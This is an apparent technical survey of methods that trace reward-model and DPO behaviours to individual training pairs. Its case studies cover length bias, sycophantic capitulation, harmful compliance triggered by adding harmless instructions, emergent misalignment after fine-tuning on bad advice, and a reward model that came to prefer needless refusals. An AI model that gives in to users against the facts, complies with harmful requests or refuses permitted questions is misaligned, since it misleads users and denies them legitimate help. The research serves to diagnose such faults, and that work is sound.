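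For the inverse Hessian, they used an approximation called DataInf. It treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one for each training pair, built from that pair's loss gradient v. Inverting the average is hard, but each simple matrix has an easy inverse, so DataInf averages the inverses instead:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ [I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv)]

where n is the number of training pairs and λ is a damping constant. The order matters: for the numbers 2 and 8, the average of the inverses is 0.31 and the inverse of the average is 0.20. In exchange for this error, the whole calculation reduces to dot products between gradients.

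Min and colleagues also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 by shuffling its entries, giving them random signs and summing them in bins. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected the flips about equally well.

The table compares the influence scores with four baselines. Average precision is the precision–recall measure from the test with planted summaries, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

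| Method | Length: AUROC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUROC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy of its prediction | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance to validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Distance to nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
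| Random order | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

The two distance methods compare the model's internal activations on training and validation pairs. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro which response was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, the influence scores found more flipped labels than the distance methods or the two language models, though they beat GPT-4o by only 5.3% on length.

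As with the swapped place names, the AUROC makes the detector look more useful than it is. To catch 80% of the length flips, the detector also has to flag 34% of the untouched pairs. About 790 of the 5,500 flagged pairs are flipped, so someone checking them by hand would find six false alarms for every hit.

The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, word count. Flagging every pair whose chosen response is longer would catch all the length flips. In the validation data, people preferred the longer response 57% of the time. If the untouched training data is similar, this rule would have an AUROC of about 0.7, better than all four baselines. The gradients improve on this rule too, but by much less than they improve on the baselines in the table. Sycophancy has no such shortcut, so the AUROC of 0.711 there is the more impressive result.

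Min and colleagues then ranked the original dataset, without planted flips. Four annotators, including two co-authors, judged pairs without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 47 of the top 100 labels from the Concise search, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. For the Less Sycophantic search, the counts were 55 and 33. Ranking by these scores evidently turns up questionable labels in real data. A comparison with random pairs whose chosen responses were equally long would show how much of the length result comes from the gradients.

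### Length or quality?

In each pair from the Concise set, the preferred response is both shorter and, in the labeler's opinion, better. Min and colleagues tested what the scores depend on by repeating the search with a Verbose set, in which people had preferred the longer response. The AUROC fell to 0.202, far below chance.

A simple model explains how that can happen. Let Q be the part of a reward-gap gradient that makes a better response score higher, and L the part that makes a longer response score higher. A Concise pair has the gradient Q − L, and a Verbose pair has Q + L. A planted flip prefers a longer and probably worse response, so its gradient is L − Q. If Q and L are orthogonal, the inner products are

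Concise: (Q − L)·(L − Q) = −|Q|² − |L|²

Verbose: (Q + L)·(L − Q) = |L|² − |Q|²

If quality dominated, the flips would appear harmful with both sets. They appeared helpful with the Verbose set, so length must have contributed more than quality. An AUROC of 0.202 is almost as far below 0.5 as 0.800 is above it, which suggests that quality contributed very little.

Retraining supports the same conclusion. Min and colleagues report that after they flipped the labels of the highest-scoring training pairs and retrained the model, its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on the Concise set and fell from 45% to 38% on the Verbose set. The table restates these accuracies as the percentage of pairs on which the model preferred the shorter response.

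| Training labels | Shorter preferred, Concise set | Shorter preferred, Verbose set | Accuracy on both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9 | 55.1 | 47.1 |
| Same, after flipping the top 9.84% | 64.1 | 61.9 | 49.3 |
| Original labels | 58.5 | 58.2 | 49.0 |

None of the three models predicts which response people preferred better than chance. The flips made the reward model favour short answers more often, whether or not they were better. In the sycophancy experiment, by contrast, flipping the top 6.26% raised accuracy on the two validation sets combined from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the original labels. That looks like a real improvement, although the two sets have only 321 pairs and the researchers had used the Less Sycophantic pairs to choose the flips.

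Combining the two validation sets can separate length from quality. Their average gradients are Q − L and Q + L, so the sum leaves quality and the difference leaves length. This assumes that Q is the same in both sets, which is doubtful. If labelers like long answers, a short response that won probably had a larger advantage in quality.

Constructed pairs avoid the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures length bias on school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be very brief or padded to hundreds of words. For attribution, y+ could be the padded correct answer and y− the brief one, so the reward gap would mostly reflect length. An analyst should measure the average gap across such pairs before attributing it, because the paper finds that an older reward model rewards verbosity while some recent ones penalize it. Assuming the usual bias could lead the analyst to search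 for the source of a preference the model doesn't have.

Even a target that isolates length doesn't identify which training labels are wrong. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, labelers chose the longer response in 73% of the judgments where it had at least 1.5 times as many words. Some may have been impressed by the length itself, while others may have preferred the response because it covered more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing the lengths in preference data lowers overall accuracy and more than doubles the failure rate on prompts where people want the longer answer. Deleting every pair that trained a reward model to score longer responses higher would also remove some good judgments.

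### Correcting a labeler

Min and colleagues also simulated a labeler using the scores as a guide. In the simulation, Alice is an expert who has time to label only 432 pairs, and Bob is a non-expert who labels 8,218. Both see the same human ratings of each response's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each prefers the response with the higher score on their own weighted sum of these ratings. Alice puts most weight on correctness and a negative weight on verbosity. One version of Bob gives complexity and verbosity about three times as much weight as correctness.

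The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed each training pair's influence on the loss for Alice's pairs. They split Bob's pairs at the median influence score and treated the more harmful half as mistakes. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the halves using the differences in the four ratings, and used its coefficients as Bob's new weights.

Averaged over five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice's labels started at 73% and increased by 15.8%. The same procedure with either of the two distance baselines reduced agreement. The much better labels improved the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. The simulation makes the task easy, because Alice and Bob agree on every rating and differ only in four weights. Real labelers may disagree about whether an answer is correct, and adjusting the weight on correctness can't fix that.

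### Pruning preference pairs

When the goal is to improve a reward model overall, the validation pairs can be chosen at random instead of targeted. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried this on TL;DR, a dataset in which people chose between two summaries of the same text. They kept about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B. They averaged each training pair's influence on the loss over 100 random validation pairs, deleted the most harmful pairs and retrained.

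They restricted the Hessian H to the 0.12% of parameters that training had changed. They then used the conjugate gradient method to solve (H + λI)v = g, where g is the loss gradient of a validation pair. This method improves an initial guess for v step by step without writing out H.

The best result was a 1.5% gain in accuracy after deleting 10% of the training pairs, which was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy between 55% and 75% is about 1.5 percentage points, so the experiment could not have reliably detected a gain of this size. Deleting 15% gave about the same accuracy as training on all the pairs. At 10%, choosing which pairs to delete by influence score worked better than choosing them at random or by gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. Those two methods performed about equally well.

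Gradient similarity was better than influence scores at finding helpful pairs. Deleting the 30% of pairs it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, compared with roughly 56% when the pairs were selected by influence score. The two methods largely agreed on which pairs were most harmful, but hardly at all on which were most helpful. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that the loss curves more sharply around harmful pairs, which would make curvature more important for finding them.

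The task was also unusual because the researchers removed the original text to save computation, so the reward model compared two summaries without knowing what they summarized. It could learn to prefer clear or specific wording but could not check a summary against its source. If a label depended on a factual error in one of the summaries, the pair would look like noise, and pruning might remove it even though a real reward model needs such judgments.

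### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 pairs

The strongest causal evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' attempt to remove length and formatting bias from a reward model. They trained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to separate style from correctness. RM-Bench has three versions of each response: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. It pairs every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one. The right response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. The model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, which indicates a strong preference for elaborate answers.

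Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered copies of the model that still fit the training data, instead of using gradients and a Hessian. They recorded each copy's loss on every training pair and benchmark split. If the two losses tend to fall together, giving the training pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. They call their measure of how the losses vary together a susceptibility, and it estimates much the same thing as an influence score. They combined the susceptibilities into a weight for each pair, chosen to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then retrained the model with these weights.

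Averaged over five seeds, Hard accuracy rose to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell to 73.6%, while the overall average barely changed. But the retrained model got much worse at judging responses to one category of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the Easy comparisons in this category, where a full answer should beat a shorter refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the model preferred the refusal nearly half the time.

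Wang and colleagues suspected that the drop in accuracy came from down-weighting training pairs of the same kind, in which a judge had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. They found 2,112 such pairs, under 3% of the data, with an average weight of 0.27 compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Length explained about 60% of the difference in weight. When they set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained, the drop in accuracy shrank by about two thirds, from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

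This result is for a group of training pairs, which the researchers found by looking for pairs that resembled the failure rather than simply reading down a ranking. A more specific target, with separate losses for each subject area, also prevented most of the damage. Accuracy on the affected comparisons fell by only 1.7 points, but the gain on Hard comparisons was 10.2 points instead of 14.2, and accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

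The susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours to compute. The weights could be reused within the Gemma 2 family, where they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one. They raised it by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The targets and the main test both came from RM-Bench, so these gains may overstate the improvement on other comparisons.

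### Preferences that no label taught

An influence ranking always places some examples at the top, even when the preference data did not cause the behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds of response, which suggests starting a search for sycophancy with those pairs. However, the argument applies to an ideal reward model with unlimited data and capacity. A real reward model learns all the preferences with the same parameters, which come from a language model that already has tendencies.

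*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built from Llama and Gemma and trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama models tended to favor words about agency and the Gemma models words about communion. More preference data narrowed the gap, but some models still showed it after more than 630,000 preferences. Such a bias comes from pretraining, so searching the preference pairs would find pairs that strengthen or weaken it but not its origin.

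A reward model can also have a length bias that doesn't come from the labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic-HH after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. At 50% the labels contain no information, yet the correlation between reward and length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels. The reward gaps shrank as the noise increased, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If all judges would agree on a pair but a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the best-fitting gap is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at 10% noise, 0.85 at 30% and 0 at 50%. In practice, small gaps remain at 50%, and they tend to favour longer responses.

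Retraining on random labels is therefore a useful control before blaming labelers for a bias. If the reward gap under study stays just as large, the labels did not cause it. If the gap disappears, the labels matter, and it makes sense to ask which ones.

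## Attributing the behaviour of models trained on preference pairs

An analyst can use the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred completions as the measurement function for a DPO-trained model, because DPO's loss depends on the same gap, even though DPO uses no separate reward model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences, a high reward with a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the reference model. For a reward function r, the best model under this penalty gives each response the probability

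p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Any language model therefore has an implicit reward relative to a reference model. The term with Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two responses, like the free offset in the Bradley–Terry model. The implicit reward gap is

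Δ = β[gap(x) − gap_ref(x)]

where gap_ref is the reference model's own log-probability gap. For a training pair z with prompt x_z, chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is −log σ(Δ_z), or in full

L(z, θ) = −log σ(β log [p(y_w | x_z) / p_ref(y_w | x_z)] − β log [p(y_l | x_z) / p_ref(y_l | x_z)])

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability gap between refusing the balloon question and answering it with instructions is 2 in the trained model and −1 in the reference model. The implicit reward gap is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% chance that a judge would prefer the refusal. The trained model gives the refusal 7.4 times the probability of the instructions.

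When the reference model is fixed, gap_ref is a constant and

∇Δ = β∇gap(x)

Using the implicit reward gap as the target instead of the log-probability gap multiplies every training example's score by β and leaves the ranking unchanged. A training pair's score has the same form as for a reward model, except that Δ_z in the weight σ(−Δ_z) is the implicit reward gap. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the DPO version and simplifies it to a dot product by dropping the curvature term. DPO usually starts from a copy of the reference model, so at the start of training Δ_z is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With β at 0.1, a pair's log-probability gap has to grow by 22 before its weight falls to 0.1.

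### When the reference model changes

The reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model that DPO starts from. Removing some of the SFT data would therefore change the reference model too, and the two targets would no longer match.

An idealized case shows how much attributions can differ between the implicit reward gap and the log-probability gap. Suppose the preference labels imply an implicit reward gap of 2.2 on the balloon pair and DPO fits it exactly. With β at 0.1, the final log-probability gap is gap_ref + 22, or 21 if gap_ref is −1. If removing some refusals from the SFT data lowers gap_ref to −4, the final log-probability gap falls by 3, to 18. The implicit reward gap stays at 2.2, so an analyst who used it as the target would wrongly conclude that the SFT refusals had no effect.

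For SFT data, the target should therefore be the final model's log-probability gap. These scores are harder to compute because an SFT example doesn't appear in the DPO loss and affects it only through the starting point and the reference model. A rough substitute is to score SFT examples by their influence on the SFT model's gap and assume that DPO preserves the effect. Retraining both stages on a few altered datasets would test that assumption.

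The same problem can arise with preference data. When the original SFT model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues train a reference model on the chosen responses. Deleting a preference pair then also changes the reference model, a change the usual influence formula omits.

### One response or two

A demonstration is a training example with one response, which ordinary fine-tuning makes more likely. Its influence on the gap is

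∇gap(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(y | x_z)

For a preference pair trained with DPO, the influence is

βσ(−Δ_z) ∇gap(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇log p(y_w | x_z) − ∇log p(y_l | x_z)]

where H is the curvature of whichever loss trained the model. In a pair, the rejected response counts as much as the chosen one, with the opposite sign. A recipe for lentil soup, used as a demonstration, should have little effect on whether the model refuses the balloon question. The same recipe, paired with a rejected refusal to discuss soup, directly discourages needless refusals. To understand a high-scoring pair, one therefore has to read both responses and look at how they differ. A pair can also lower the probability of both its responses, the displacement problem that *Rethinking DPO* (2025) examines.

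In one case the rejected response has no average effect. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that if the rejected responses come from the model being trained, DPO approximates ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen ones. The main reason is that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own responses:

Σ_y p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = Σ_y ∇p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

At the first step, when all pairs have the same weight, subtracting the rejected responses' gradients adds only noise unless those responses come from another source, such as a weaker model. In that case, the rejected responses have a systematic effect.

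In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer when a user objected to its correct answer to a factual question. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. About half of the preference data paired a chosen response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user. Training on this half alone gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%.

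Fine-tuning on the chosen responses as demonstrations produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that contrast responses matched or exceeded it. The model therefore learned most of this behaviour from the difference between the two sources. An analyst who read only the chosen responses would miss much of the cause.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a safety failure in OLMo 2 7B to individual preference pairs. The model's developers had trained it with DPO on 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-scoring response as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

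After DPO, the model still refused harmful requests that appeared alone, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a constraint on format. Xiao and Aranguri tested the model on 120 such prompts, with 100 responses to each, and an AI judge rated 7.63% of the responses harmful, compared with close to zero for the SFT model. They found this behaviour, which nobody had planted, by grouping prompts whose responses had changed in similar ways during DPO.

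Their ranking compares two differences between internal activations. Let ā(x, y) be the SFT model's average activation at layer 20 over the tokens of response y. For a test prompt x and a training pair z, the differences are

v_behaviour = ā(x, new response) − ā(x, old response)

v_z = ā(x_z, accepted response) − ā(x_z, rejected response)

The DPO model generates the new response and the SFT model generates the old one, but the activations for both come from the SFT model. Xiao and Aranguri averaged v_behaviour over 150 prompts that triggered the failure, then ranked the training pairs by the cosine similarity between this average and each pair's v_z. To check that the average vector represented the behaviour, they added it to the SFT model's activations. The rate of harmful responses to the triggering prompts rose from 0% to 29%, while responses to requests without the extra instruction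 changed little.

In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted response complied and the rejected response refused. Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model from the SFT checkpoint after either deleting the top-ranked pairs or switching their labels so that the refusal became the accepted response. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after each intervention.

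| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation differences | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| AI judge of toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Activation differences gave the best results with 30,000 pairs, reducing the rate of harmful responses to 2.9% when the pairs were deleted and 1.7% when they were switched. Both rates are much lower than with random selection. But switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96%, so nearly half of the improvement from switching didn't depend on finding the right pairs. Unlike deletion, switching also reduced accuracy on a school mathematics benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%, whether the pairs were random or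 top-ranked.

With only 3,000 pairs, the gradient and judge rankings worked better for deletion. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The results for random deletion range from 6.67% to 8.18% with no trend, which suggests that retraining adds at least a percentage point of noise, so some of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

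The results for switching also don't match the influence formula. The earlier comparison of flipped and deleted labels implies that switching a pair should have about twice the effect of deleting it while its implicit reward gap is near zero. But with 3,000 pairs, switching had much less effect than deletion for all three rankings. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the others. Estimates that assume small changes were a poor guide to the size of these interventions' effects.

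For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri then identified the four models whose accepted responses were most over-represented near the top, and deleted every pair containing a response from any of them. With the main ranking, this lowered the rate to 2.33%. With a variant that scored each pair by its highest cosine with any of the 150 separate vectors, it lowered the rate to 1.17%. That deletion removed at least 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, and the study did not test deleting the pairs of four randomly chosen models for comparison.

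#### The gradient baseline

The gradient method was also contrastive. Xiao and Aranguri adapted LESS to DPO and built the query from the same 150 prompts, labelling the harmful response to each as accepted and a harmless one as rejected. The query was the gradient of the DPO loss on these pairs. For each pair, this gradient equals −βσ(−Δ)∇gap, so it points opposite to the gradient of the log-probability gap. The experiment compares two ways of using the same contrast, so it doesn't test whether a contrast works better than a one-sided target.

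The experiment also didn't test the best available estimate of the gap's influence. To save computation, the researchers trained a small adapter on a random 5% of the preference data, computed gradients only for the adapter, and compressed them to 8,192 numbers. They also used the Adam optimizer's scaling instead of an inverse Hessian. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy further down the ranking, which could explain why deleting 30,000 pairs was less effective than deleting 12,000. But switching the same 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses to 2.51%, so the longer list was still useful.

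Ranking all the pairs on an H100 GPU took 12 hours (about $30) with activation differences and 128 hours (about $320) with gradients. The AI judge cost about $500. These figures exclude the search for the 150 queries that both the activation and gradient methods needed. For that search, the researchers started with 8,000 generated prompts and sampled 100 responses per prompt from each checkpoint, both with and without the extra instruction, or 3.2 million responses in total. The judge needed only a definition of toxicity.

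### What activation differences leave out

Subtracting activations removes some of the same content as subtracting log-probabilities. If two responses share an opening, the model's activations on that opening are identical. But the method averages activations over each response's tokens, so the opening cancels completely only when the responses are the same length. The same is true of the per-token gap. Activations may also represent meaning better than gradients do, so refusals worded differently may have similar activations.

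The cosine between two activation differences measures similarity. It doesn't estimate how the gap would change if a pair had a different weight, because it contains no loss and no derivative with respect to the parameters. A pair the model has already learned can get the same score as one it still gets wrong. The cosine ignores the size of the difference, so two near-identical refusals can score as high as a refusal and a compliant answer if their small difference points the right way. The method also assumes that training on a pair moves the model's behaviour along the line between the pair's two responses, but the cases of displacement show that this assumption can fail. Retraining therefore provides all the causal evidence in the study.

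#### Sycophancy spread across a dataset

Blank and colleagues used activation differences to look for the pairs that made OLMo 3 sycophantic. Deleting up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect on its sycophancy. They conclude that the cause is spread throughout the data rather than concentrated in a few bad pairs.

Other evidence in the paper supports this. Only 4% of the examples were multi-turn conversations. A search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the model didn't wrongly give in in any of them. The chosen responses agreed with the user about as often as the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen response in only 10.6% of cases. So a search that began by comparing agreeing and correcting responses, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* would suggest, would mostly have found pairs that discourage sycophancy.

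The failed deletion is weaker evidence. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the Qwen half of the data was enough to produce the full effect. That half contains 125,000 pairs, so 65,000 would remain even if every deleted pair came from it. Even a good ranking might not have helped much at this scale. The researchers also changed the method by taking the new response's activations from the DPO model instead of the SFT model. When Xiao and Aranguri tried this for harmful compliance, adding the resulting vector produced harmful responses 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the original version. A vector built this way also contains differences between the two models that are unrelated to the text they produced.

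Blank and colleagues tried a second contrast, called logit-linear selection. It measures how much an instruction s, which describes the target behaviour, shifts a model's preference between the two responses in a training pair:

[log p(y_w | x_z, s) − log p(y_l | x_z, s)] − [log p(y_w | x_z) − log p(y_l | x_z)]

The method computes the difference of differences D from the sycophancy example, with an instruction in place of the user's opinion and a training pair in place of the query, then divides it by the combined length of the responses. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3% compared with 25,000 random pairs, and made no difference with the developers' own training settings. The method did work on another preference dataset, Tulu 2.5.

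If every pair contributes a little, even perfect influence scores won't give the analyst a short list of examples to remove. Adding up the scores by source is more useful. In 15 training runs with different pairs of source models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate. Choosing sources that are about equally sycophantic would therefore be more promising than deleting individual pairs.

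### Contrasts with a concept vector

To keep irrelevant content out of the target, *Concept Influence* uses a concept's activation instead of the model's output. If v is the vector for the concept and a(x) is the model's activation on a text x at some layer, the score in the notation used here is

−∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

In one example, a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions advised a user to take violent revenge, in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. When the attribution target was the answer itself, the most influential groups of training data concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. When the target was a vector for "evil", they concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

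The log-probability gap could also remove the legal terms, but only with a suitable y−. An answer that discourages violence while mentioning the same identity checks and privacy laws would cancel much of that content, whereas a short refusal would leave most of it in place. The table compares the gap with the two activation-based methods.

| | Log-probability gap | Activation differences | Concept vector |
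|---|---|---|---|
| What cancels | Effects that change both log-probabilities equally | Average activations common to both responses | Changes in activation at right angles to the vector |
| What the analyst needs | A second response to the same prompt | Old and new responses to many prompts, and a choice of layer | A vector for the concept, a choice of layer, and texts to measure it on |
| What the score estimates | Change in the odds between two responses | Similarity between a training pair and a behaviour change | Change in the concept's activation |

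A concept vector is most useful when the behaviour can take many forms and no single pair of completions represents it well. But a stronger activation doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. A history of war crimes might activate an "evil" vector without making the model more likely to give cruel advice. The gap between the preferred and dispreferred completions at least measures a choice between two outputs.

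Finding a vector also often requires paired responses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) subtracts average activations on non-sycophantic responses from those on sycophantic ones, then projects the data from each training stage onto the resulting direction. If the two sets of responses differ in length or format, the vector will reflect those differences, as the gap would. Habibi and colleagues contrasted the subjects of prompts instead of responses. They selected 75 internal features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and used them to predict refusal. On harmful prompts alone, the features predicted refusal with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

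#### How well concept vectors worked

*Concept Influence* tests the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that were half benign and half bad, removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. Concept vectors outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets for the "evil" trait. Training on the highest-ranked 10–20% of examples often produced a worse model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1% to about 10%.

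The comparison did not include a contrastive baseline. For ordinary influence functions, the researchers used a one-sided target, the average gradient of the responses that a judge had rated highest for the trait. Concept vectors might still do better than a well-matched contrastive baseline, but the experiments didn't test this.

The paper also tests methods that need less compute, which compare training texts with the vector directly, and derives them by simplifying the formula in two steps. The first step drops the Hessian. The remaining formula contains a matrix M, which describes how a parameter change that alters the activations on the training text also alters them on the query. The second step replaces M with the identity matrix. This assumes that whatever the model learns from one text carries over fully to any other, which is plausible for similar texts but much less so for a mathematics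 problem and a question about revenge.

The results fit that explanation. The simplest method, which takes the dot product of v with the training text's activation, worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed completely when the fine-tuning data consisted of mathematical mistakes. *Concept Influence* recommends methods with full gradients when the fine-tuning data differs a lot from the test questions. The simple method took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the full concept score took 1,170 seconds, excluding the Hessian.

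On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, the simple method gave the best trade-off between safety and usefulness. A model trained on the 5% of examples that the method ranked safest matched the instruction-following score of a model trained on the full dataset, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

### Building a contrast from judge scores

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, also studied emergent misalignment, but kept the model's responses as the target. They sampled ten responses to each test question and had an AI judge score each from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They subtracted the question's average score from each response's score and weighted the response's gradient by the difference. If three responses score 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6 and the weights are 3, 2 and −5. The weights add to zero, so any component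 that all the gradients share cancels.

Leaving aside any normalization for length, this is a weighted average of log-probability gaps. For n responses with scores sᵢ and average s̄,

Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) ∇log p(yᵢ | x) = (1/n) Σ_{i<j} (sᵢ − sⱼ) [∇log p(yᵢ | x) − ∇log p(yⱼ | x)]

Each pair of responses contributes its gap, weighted by the difference in their judge scores, so a question whose ten responses all get the same score contributes nothing. Nobody has to write a second response, and both responses are in the model's own style. However, the responses aren't closely matched, so if the misaligned ones tend to be shorter, the measurement still partly reflects length.

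The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice. After it was trained on career advice, about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Deleting the most influential 20% of the examples reduced this to about 40%, deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and random deletion barely changed it. They trained 12 models for each filtering experiment, which makes these modest differences more reliable than single runs would.

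The examples that look worst are evidently not always the ones that change the model most. Deleting the examples that a safety classifier considered most harmful had no significant effect. In a second dataset, half good and half bad advice, the same classifier separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Filtering by influence scores still changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by the classifier.

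Paulo and colleagues did not repeat the ranking without subtracting the average score, so we can't tell from their results how much the contrast contributed. They found that the scores depend on the model. Scores from different training runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Rankings from other models were also generally less effective for filtering OLMo's data, so an analyst should compute the scores on the model whose behaviour needs explaining.
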